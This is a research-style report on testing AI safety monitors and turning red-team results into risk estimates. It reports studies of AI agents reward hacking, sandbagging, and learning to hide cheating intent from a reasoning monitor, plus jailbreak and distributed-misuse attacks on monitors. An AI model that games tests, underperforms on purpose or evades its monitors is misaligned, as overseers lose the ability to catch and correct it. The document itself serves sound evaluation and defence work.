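At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the problem runs. Letting a monitor read the agent's reasoning helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a cheat has to appear in the agent's code, while an agent can underperform without leaving any evidence in its output.

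Given one problem run and one harmless run at random, the best monitor would rate the problem run as more suspicious 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging. The two groups differ in what the agent did as well as in why it did it, so this gap doesn't show that prompted misbehaviour is harder to detect than natural misbehaviour. METR looked for natural sandbagging but found none, so a fairer test would compare prompted and natural reward hacking on the same tasks.

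Both groups also have biases. METR used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for all of the sandbagging runs, partly because the other models it tried followed the instructions far less often. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, which would have revealed the sabotage. METR had another model delete those remarks, and found no incorrect edits in a check of 100 runs. But the edited reasoning still comes from a model following instructions rather than acting on its own motive. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic.

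The natural cases came from searches for odd scores and suspicious words, along with some automated classification, so cheating that produced a normal score and used none of those words was less likely to turn up. METR presumed the 8,229 unreviewed runs were harmless, but estimates that 6% of them, about 494, are mislabelled. If most of those contain unnoticed misbehaviour, they outnumber the 171 confirmed natural cases by almost three to one. These errors don't affect the published miss rates, because METR reported the monitors' results only for reviewed runs, but they suggest how much a search for natural cases can overlook.

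MALT's many prompted cases can also hide a weakness on the natural ones. A monitor that missed 10% of the prompted cases and 40% of the natural ones would miss only 13% overall.

METR itself considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary evidence that a monitor can detect real-world risks. Some kinds of sandbagging may leave no trace in a transcript, so a better monitor would not catch them.

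#### Misbehaviour that training rewarded

An optimised policy is more worrying because its training may have taught it what the monitor misses. The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained coding agents that had opportunities to cheat. A second model read the agents' reasoning, and the team included that model's verdict in the training reward.

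With a little of this training, the agents became more capable and cheated less. With too much, they still cheated at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor was no longer useful for catching it.

MALT includes a milder test of the same danger. METR rewrote the agents' reasoning in four ways that made it harder to follow, and the monitors' results barely changed. METR chose these rewrites in advance, whereas OpenAI's agents received a reward whenever they got past the monitor. The two studies also used different agents and monitors, so the comparison is loose. Still, the contrast resembles the results for human and automated attackers, where tests with fixed disguises did not reliably show what an attacker could do with feedback.

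A developer can avoid the most direct version of this problem by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Weaker pressure may remain if a company trains several versions of a model and keeps releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms, because this selects for both good behaviour and undetected bad behaviour. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in practice, but selecting among a handful of models gives evasion far fewer chances to develop than millions of training steps do.

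### Choosing a stand-in for the agent

#### Human testers

Human testers are useful because they can imagine harms the developer hasn't seen yet, and they don't need a model's cooperation. But a person may not think like an agent. A human tester tends to picture a dishonest employee, who works slowly and worries about punishment. An agent can read a large code repository in minutes, run many steps without getting tired, and make mistakes that no employee would.

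This objection is much weaker for a monitor that sees only actions than for one that also reads the agent's reasoning. A harmful command does the same damage whoever thought of it, so a human plan is a fair test of an action-only monitor as long as the agent could have carried it out. But reasoning written by a person, or by a model to fit a person's plan, may not resemble the reasoning the agent would produce in a real attack.

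Testers can also combine the two sources. *Better Attacks for Better Monitors* reports that, for agent monitors, human plans strengthened by models made harder tests than attacks that models produced on their own.

#### Prompted models

A prompted model acts and writes much as the real agent would, because it may be the same model. Its main weakness is that, because developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, it may make a weak attempt at the attack instead of refusing openly. The monitor would then look good because the attack was weak. METR had trouble getting some models to follow its instructions at all, which shows that compliance varies a lot between models.

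A tester can check for this by giving the same model a harmless task of equal difficulty. If the model does far better on the harmless task, the attack results probably understate its ability. Training the model to cooperate with red-teaming would also help, but the tested agent would then be slightly different from the one users have.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. If the attacker and the monitor are versions of the same model, and neither recognises a certain action as dangerous, the attacker won't use it in an attack, the monitor wouldn't flag it, and the test won't reveal the problem. If the real agent has the same blind spot, it won't use the action deliberately either, but it might still take it by accident, and a later version might recognise the danger. Attacks written by people or by other developers' models would be more likely to expose the gap.

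When the attacker and the monitor are similar models, the monitor can also look worse than it would against other attackers, because a model may be unusually good at predicting what a copy of itself will find convincing. This advantage is realistic if the operator uses one model to monitor another from the same family, as many developers do for convenience. In that case, the test should include that pairing along with others.

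#### Optimised policies

Training an agent to evade the monitor removes any doubt about whether it is trying to. The usual objection is that the trained agent may be far worse than anything a developer would release. OpenAI rewarded its agents for escaping detection, which a careful developer tries not to do. A monitor that often misses such an agent's behavior therefore won't necessarily miss as much in ordinary use.

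If a monitor catches prompted misbehaviour but fails completely against a policy optimised to evade it, its good results hold only while no training process rewards evasion. A developer can examine its own training for such rewards. If the monitor also withstands the optimised policy, the developer has much stronger evidence that the monitor works, and can worry less about training pressures the developer failed to notice.

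Results from an optimised policy still depend on how it was trained. Panfilov and colleagues note that models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. An optimised policy may similarly have learned the quirks of one monitor, so its failure against another is weak evidence that the second monitor is good. Testing each monitor therefore requires training a policy against it, which makes this the most expensive of the three stand-ins.

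### How long will human testers remain informative?

If models keep improving and people don't, human testers may eventually stop finding weaknesses even where serious ones remain. Panfilov and colleagues tried to predict when this might happen. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests, using four automated methods that imitate human jailbreaking. An attack on a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

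Attackers did well while they were at least as capable as the target, and their success fell sharply once the target was more capable. To describe the pattern, the team took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted it to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. The typical relationship across targets was then:

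logit(success rate per request) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For a human attacker, they assumed a score of 89.8%. Putting this into the formula gives the following predictions:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted human success per request |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 85% | +0.44 | 49% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

At a success rate of 2%, a test with 50 requests would produce about one success. Two systems of quite different strength could easily tie at zero or one, so human testers would lose the ability to rank them before the systems became safe against stronger attackers.

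The exact figures are not very reliable. Near the top of an exam, small differences in score become large ones in log-odds, so moving from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of almost five. A few errors in the exam's answer key could change the prediction as much as a real difference in ability. An exam score is also a strange way to describe a human attacker. A person can remember what worked last month and apply it to a new problem, which the four automated methods could not do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

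Safety training also affects how hard a model is to jailbreak, separately from its capability. Four early models in Meta's Llama series were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Two equally capable model families may therefore need very different amounts of human effort to test.

Events since 2025 have broadly fitted the forecast. In one cybersecurity test, two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, according to 智东西. In Anthropic's comparison of cyber attackers, Anvil broke every pairing of task and model it tried. The two results are compatible, because breaking separate tasks is easier than finding one template that works for many. But a developer who had only the experts' result might have been far too confident.

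The study measured whether the target model itself would comply, so applying its findings to monitors needs another step. When an agent is the adversary, the abilities of the tester, the agent and the monitor all matter. Operators often use a cheaper, weaker model as the monitor because it has to check everything the agent does. A weaker monitor can still be effective. In OpenAI's 2025 study, GPT-4o successfully monitored the stronger o3-mini by reading its reasoning. Access to the reasoning helps less if the agent learns to keep its intentions out of it.

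If an agent is more capable than both its monitor and the human testers, it could probably evade the monitor whenever the testers can, so their success is still useful evidence of a weakness. But their failure is little evidence that the agent would fail too. Human testers will therefore remain useful for finding faults for longer than for showing that a monitor is safe. Their wider range of ideas, as in Anthropic's comparison of strategies, is another reason to keep them involved.

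### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring evidence

A developer has to combine all of this evidence to decide whether a monitor is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's wishes is unlikely. It gives several reasons, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The report describes how Anthropic tests the automated monitor that reviews its staff's use of the models after the fact. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

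Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

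The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A developer's unpublished results may therefore be worse than the ones outsiders can read.

The review was also limited in scope, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not attack the monitor themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their criticism is persuasive because they found the weaknesses in Anthropic's own material, but their agreement about the level of risk is weaker support because they could not check whether that material was complete.

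Their reason for agreeing also weakens as models become more capable. If the risk is low mainly because today's models could not do much harm undetected, safety will depend more on the monitor with each more capable model. A miss rate measured against one model's misbehaviour, natural or prompted, may not apply to its successor, so the developer would have to repeat the tests with the new model as the attacker before relying on the monitor to contain it.

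## How do you turn a sample of attacks into an estimate of risk?

A red-team test can measure a separate miss rate for each type of attack. To estimate risk from those rates, a developer also needs to know how common each type is in real use and how much harm a missed attack does. Both are often guesses, and the rarest type can account for most of the estimated risk.

### The weighted miss rate

The overall miss rate is an average of the rates for each type, weighted by how common the types are:

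M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Here M is the overall miss rate, w₁ is the share of real harmful cases that belong to type 1, and m₁ is the monitor's miss rate on that type. The shares add up to 1.

Take an invented monitor for a coding agent. In real use, 95% of the agent's harmful actions are ordinary errors, 4% are misbehaviour that someone prompted, and 1% are evasions by an optimised policy. The monitor misses 17% of the errors, 6% of the prompted misbehaviour and 60% of the optimised evasions, so:

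M = 0.95 × 0.17 + 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.1699

The overall miss rate is about 17%, the same as the rate for errors alone. Someone who saw only the total would not know that the monitor misses most optimised evasions.

Missed cases also differ in how much harm they do. If h₁ is the average harm from a missed case of type 1, the expected harm per harmful case is w₁m₁h₁ + w₂m₂h₂ + w₃m₃h₃. Suppose a missed error does 1 unit of harm, missed prompted misbehaviour does 10 and a missed optimised evasion does 100. For every 10,000 harmful cases:

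| Type | Cases | Missed | Harm from missed cases | Share of missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 9,500 | 1,615 | 1,615 | 21% |
| Prompted misbehaviour | 400 | 24 | 240 | 3% |
| Optimised evasions | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 76% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,699 | 7,855 | 100% |

A developer can cut the overall miss rate from 17% to 9% by halving the miss rate on errors, but this removes only 10% of the missed harm. Halving the miss rate on optimised evasions removes 38% of the missed harm, though it barely changes the overall rate.

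The yearly risk also depends on how many harmful cases there are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The estimate multiplies the expected number of attempts a year by the damage from a successful attempt and by the average chance of success. Red-teamers record how many hours they need to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer adds those hours to the time an attacker's project would take, so an attacker with only a few months gets less far. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, several of which come from surveys of experts.

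### Testing rare types more heavily

A test that copies the real mix of cases is a poor way to study rare types. In a sample of 1,000 harmful cases with the shares above, only about ten would be optimised evasions. If the monitor missed six of those ten, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 26% to 88%. With 300 cases of each type and the same observed miss rate, the interval would be 54% to 66%.

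The developer must then multiply each type's miss rate by its share of real attacks and add the results. Pooling three equal groups without these weights would give an overall miss rate of 28% instead of 17%, because optimised evasions would make up a third of the sample.

The same idea works for rare answers from a single model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wanted to know how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

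estimated chance = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Here n is the number of answers drawn, x is an answer, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving it, and q(x) is the unsafe version's probability. Suppose 50 of 500 answers drawn from the unsafe version are harmful, and it was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those 50. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would probably produce no harmful ones.

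This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate can be no more accurate than the judge that decides which answers are harmful. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) also found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from more common outputs, though they tested only small models.

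### When the shares are unknown

Developers can use traffic to estimate how common ordinary misbehaviour is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a representative sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. A grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. The researchers used these counts as predictions and compared them with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

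The main alternative to the simulation was a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused failures before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance.

The simulation did much less well when compared with assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst prediction was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can reduce.

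Outsiders can make similar predictions from public conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Traffic is a much weaker guide to how common deliberate evasion is. Missed attacks aren't counted, so the types that hide best look the rarest. Past traffic is also no guide to what an optimised policy that nobody has trained yet would do.

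A developer who doesn't know the shares can still publish the miss rate for each type, and readers can then apply their own. The developer can also calculate the total over a range of plausible shares. Suppose prompted misbehaviour stays at 4% in the invented example, but optimised evasions could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of cases, with errors making up the rest:

| Share of optimised evasions | Overall miss rate | Missed harm per 10,000 cases |
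|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16.6% | 2,470 |
| 1% | 17.0% | 7,855 |
| 5% | 18.7% | 31,787 |

The miss rate hardly changes, but the missed harm varies by a factor of 13. For this monitor, better information about the share of optimised evasions would be far more useful than a more precise miss rate on errors.

### Average or worst case?

A developer can avoid using the shares of each attack type by reporting only the type with the highest miss rate, in this case 60%. The best argument for this is that attackers choose their methods, so if word gets out that one kind of attack works, its share will grow. If everyone behind the prompted misbehaviour switched to optimised evasion, the overall miss rate would rise only from 17% to 19%, but missed harm would quadruple. Ordinary errors don't become more common because a monitor misses them, so an average is much more reasonable for them.

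However, the worst case depends on how the tester divides attacks into types. A tester who defines a type so narrowly that it contains only one successful attack will always find a miss rate of 100% for that type. To report a worst-case figure, the tester therefore needs to fix the types in advance, ideally based on the attacker's knowledge and resources.

Choosing a monitor by its miss rate on the attack type it misses most often can also increase harm. A replacement that misses 55% of every type would improve on the original monitor's worst case of 60%, but it would let through 65% more harm overall because it is much worse at catching the other types.

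*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optimiser searching for the worst case can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) says that automated red-teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation", because the attacker deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures. You can't tell from a list of 500 successful attacks whether such failures happen in one case in a hundred or one in a billion.

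Clymer and colleagues make cautious choices throughout their calculation, such as using red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they represent. But they warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Caution compounds when a calculation multiplies several estimates. If five of them are each three times too high, the final risk estimate is 243 times too high.

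### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of the attacks in some population, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance that the monitor catches them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is approximately p = 3/n. A monitor that catches all 300 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%. Ruling out a miss rate above one in a million would take about three million attacks without a miss.

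The n in this formula is the number of independent attacks. Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode had no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Ten runs of the same scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, so n is 72 and the bound across scenarios is 3/72, or 4.2%. Treating all 720 runs as independent would give 0.4%.

Up to 4.2% of similar scenarios could produce at least one success in ten runs. Scenarios where an attack occasionally works could be more common than that, because an attack that works 5% of the time in a particular scenario will fail in all ten runs about 60% of the time.

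Even the 4.2% applies only to attacks from the population of interest, and only if the 72 scenarios are like a random sample from it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) attaches a similar condition to estimates of the risk that remains after a search for software flaws. Those estimates hold for an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and whose search tool is no more efficient than the tester's.

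The bound on the miss rate can also be tight overall but very weak for a rare type of attack. With the shares in the invented example, a sample of 300 harmful cases would contain about three optimised evasions. If the monitor caught all 300, its overall miss rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, but its miss rate on optimised evasions could still be as high as 63%.

### Many attempts at a small chance

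An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 0.1% chance per try, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. The same formula applies without a persistent attacker. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing undetected damage on each task, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day should expect it to happen about once a day.

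Published attack success rates are often compared without accounting for the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts per request, and the second had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 responses will be harmful 98% of the time. The study's figures therefore don't show which method is better.

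The team also sent each harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that made its responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% against that model, also with about 50 tries, although a different judge scored the responses.

The number of tries per request can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models without a jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Llama looked safer than Qwen when the team drew fewer than 1,000 answers per request, but after 10,000, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully and Qwen 64%.

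The average chance of success per try is not enough to predict how many attacks will work when they are repeated, because some attacks are much more likely to succeed than others. For example, two monitors might each face 100 possible attacks with an average chance of success of 0.1% per try. If every attack on the first monitor has a 0.1% chance, about 63 of them will have worked at least once after 1,000 tries each. If one attack on the second monitor has a 10% chance and the rest have none, only that one will ever work.

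Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in real data from mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The chance of failing every try at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of tries. But the average over all problems falls much more slowly, because a few problems have extremely low chances of success. Testers should therefore estimate each attack's chance of success separately before applying the formula.

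Tries may not be independent either. If a monitor always gives identical text the same score, an exact copy of a failed attack will fail too, so the attacker has to change something. Operators can also limit the number of tries. If a monitor catches 999 attempts in 1,000 and the operator bans an account at the first alarm, an attacker will need about 1,000 accounts on average to get one attack through. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. Their main red team keeps its accounts, while another team measures how long it takes to replace a banned one. The developer then adds that time for every ban the main team would have received.

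All of these calculations also need a reliable way to recognise a successful attack. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of successes it recognises) × a + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. The judge's mistakes also affect the bound from zero failures. If the judge detects only half of all successful attacks, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

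### The chance that the next attack is new

After a long campaign, a developer may want to know whether to keep looking. Capture-recapture, discussed earlier, estimates how many strategies remain undiscovered. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Here N is the number of successful attacks so far, and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* credits the formula to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on estimating animal populations.

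Suppose testers have 200 successful attacks of 25 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This works because we can pick one of the 200 at random and treat it as the latest to arrive. Its kind would have been new if no other attack shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200.

Software testers use this method in fuzzing, where a program sends huge numbers of generated inputs to software to look for errors. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as an observation. Even before the fuzzer finds any errors, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. That limit is the chance that the input produces any new behaviour, since an error would be new behaviour.

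The formula assumes that the chance of finding each kind stays the same throughout the search. This is reasonable for a program that generates inputs at random, but an adaptive fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the software and builds on them, so its chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk in such searches. An engineer who trusted these estimates might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

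Automated attackers such as Anvil also learn from each response, so the estimate is likely to be too low for them. Repeating attacks can lower it further. If an attacker in the example above found one reliable attack and repeated it 800 times, the estimate would fall from 6% to 1.2%, even though the attacker had tried nothing new. Counting only the first success from each independent run would reduce this problem, but not the bias from learning within a run.

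The estimate can also be too high when discoveries tend to come together, as Lee and Böhme show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. For example, if one unusual attack counts as three new kinds because it combines three tricks, n₁ rises by three after a single discovery. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues developed a correction for adaptive search in software, but it would need testing on attacks against monitors before anyone relied on it there.

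### Forecasting from a small test to millions of uses

A catastrophic failure that happens once in every ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such failures from near misses.

They start by estimating, for each query in a test, the probability p that the model's response will show the harmful behaviour. This can be informative even if every response in the test was harmless, because a query with a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm is much closer to failure than one with a chance of one in a billion. They convert each probability to a score:

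s = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let S(s) be the share of queries that score above s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share is often close to a straight line:

ln S(s) = as + b

Jones and colleagues fit the slope a and the intercept b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S(s) to 1/n and solve for s:

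s = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope is negative, so the forecast score rises with n, the number of queries in a deployment. Converting the score back to a probability gives the likely risk from the worst of those queries.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

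| One query in | Chance of a harmful response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared each forecast with the worst query in a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

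A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true risk were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because measuring all the ways a response could be harmful took a lot of computation. Importance sampling reduces that computation, and Angell and colleagues used it to forecast the worst risk in a larger set of requests from a smaller one. Their forecasts were accurate, but they split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the two sets, so the larger set contained few truly new requests.

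The method assumes that queries in the test and in real use come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. If the test had only a few thousand queries, a forecast for a service that handles billions would have to extend about six orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt would make a model begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

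The forecast's error has several sources. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast may be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the common kinds. If one prompt in 100 million is of a uniquely dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about 100.

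A similar gap could make a forecast for a monitor badly wrong. If a test contained only ordinary errors and prompted misbehaviour, its highest scores might fall on a straight line and still provide no information about optimised evasions. The developer would have to include such evasions deliberately and then correct for how common they really are.

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by reaching the rare cases in stages. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, then search among similar prompts for the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. Three such stages reach one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models produced extremely long responses. But the estimates varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

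Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They caution that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

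## How should a monitor evaluation combine human and automated attacks?

People should propose attack strategies and judge which ones are realistic, and automated attackers should then turn those strategies into many strong attacks. In Anthropic's biosecurity tests, people found more kinds of strategy, but the automated attacker Anvil usually carried them out better. The final score should come from an attacker that the monitor's developers have never seen.

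### Decide what the test is for

Evaluators should first write down who the adversary is and what decision depends on the result. For a coding agent, they might write: "An outsider with stolen accounts tries to make the agent copy customer data. We will release the new monitor if it misses fewer than 10% of these attempts and wrongly flags at most 0.5% of harmless commands." The adversary determines how much access and time to give the test attackers, and the decision determines how precise the result must be. If no plausible result would change the decision, the test isn't worth running.

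The evaluators should also decide what counts as a success and tell testers before they start, so that testers don't waste effort on attacks that won't count. Anthropic disqualified nine of the 11 cyber successes that outside experts reported, because a less protected model had done some of the work.

The test should cover the whole system that people will use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic, while developing its classifiers, found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. Feeding examples straight to the classifier would miss these bugs.

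Next, the evaluators divide attacks into types before seeing any results, so that nobody can redraw the types to improve the score. For a coding agent, the types might be overeager actions, prompt injections, misuse within one conversation, misuse spread over many accounts, and deliberate evasion by the agent itself.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last distinction between kinds of misuse matters. The researchers spread harmful cybersecurity tasks over many accounts so that each conversation looked innocent. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially all the attacks that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones. An average of the two rates would have been inaccurate for both kinds of attack. If a fix stops half the attacks in a type but none of the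 rest, the type is too broad and the evaluators should split it before the next test.

### People propose, automated attackers strengthen

Human testers do better work when they know more about the system. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them about every defence. When testing Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic found that giving people sample questions and the grading criteria improved their submissions. Anthropic also gave government testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. Running the same attack on each version shows whether the monitor stopped it or the model would have refused anyway.

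Payment affects what people look for. Anthropic's bounties for these classifiers reached $35,000, and in the later campaigns the company paid more for attacks that worked on many questions than for narrower ones. That makes sense in a search for universal jailbreaks, but it gives someone with a new trick that works on only one question little reason to report it. A developer who wants a wide range of attacks should pay for each new strategy. If most submissions are variations on a few ideas, the cause is probably the payment scheme or the choice of testers.

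At least two people should then judge separately whether the stated adversary could know about each strategy and have the resources to use it. If they often disagree, the description of the adversary is probably too vague.

Automated attackers then strengthen each strategy, with the same budget for every one. The budget has to be large enough to get past a slow start. Against one defence, an attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did badly at first, then improved very quickly after a few partial successes. A tester who stopped early would have thought the defence was strong. So if an attacker is still improving when its budget runs out, the evaluators should mark the result as unfinished. People should also review a sample of the strengthened attacks again, since optimisation can turn a realistic plan into something no real adversary would produce.

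Human and automated attacks are already hard to separate in practice. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts and looks for misuse across each group. Over two months, six red-teamers produced more than 100,000 attacks on it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. That is about 280 attacks per person per day, including weekends, so software must have written most of them. Labelling this campaign "human" or "automated" would therefore give readers very little information. It would be more useful to report whether people or software chose each strategy, wrote the attacks and decided what to try next.

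The campaign led to fixes for two weaknesses in the monitor. One had let attackers delay the monitor's review of their activity. The other had kept ambiguous examples in the monitor's memory for too long, which caused false alarms.

The red-teamers could see the monitor's scores and reset its memory at any time. This is sensible when looking for weaknesses, but it would distort an estimate of the miss rate in real use, because the monitor relies on memory that a real attacker can't erase. Attackers tended to reuse variants of an attack under new accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up.

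### Measure what it costs to break the monitor

When an attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, evaluators have to compare monitors by how much effort it takes to break them. Anthropic counts how many requests Anvil needs before half of its sessions succeed in leaking hidden reasoning. That number roughly tripled as the classifiers improved. According to 智东西, the tasks came from mathematics, science and programming, and a leak counted only if it was complete enough to pass a preset threshold.

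The point at which half of the sessions have succeeded depends much less on luck than the first success does. But it describes a typical task, and a real attacker can choose the easiest one, so evaluators could also report when the first tenth of sessions succeeded. If fewer than half succeed before the budget runs out, evaluators have to report the share that succeeded instead.

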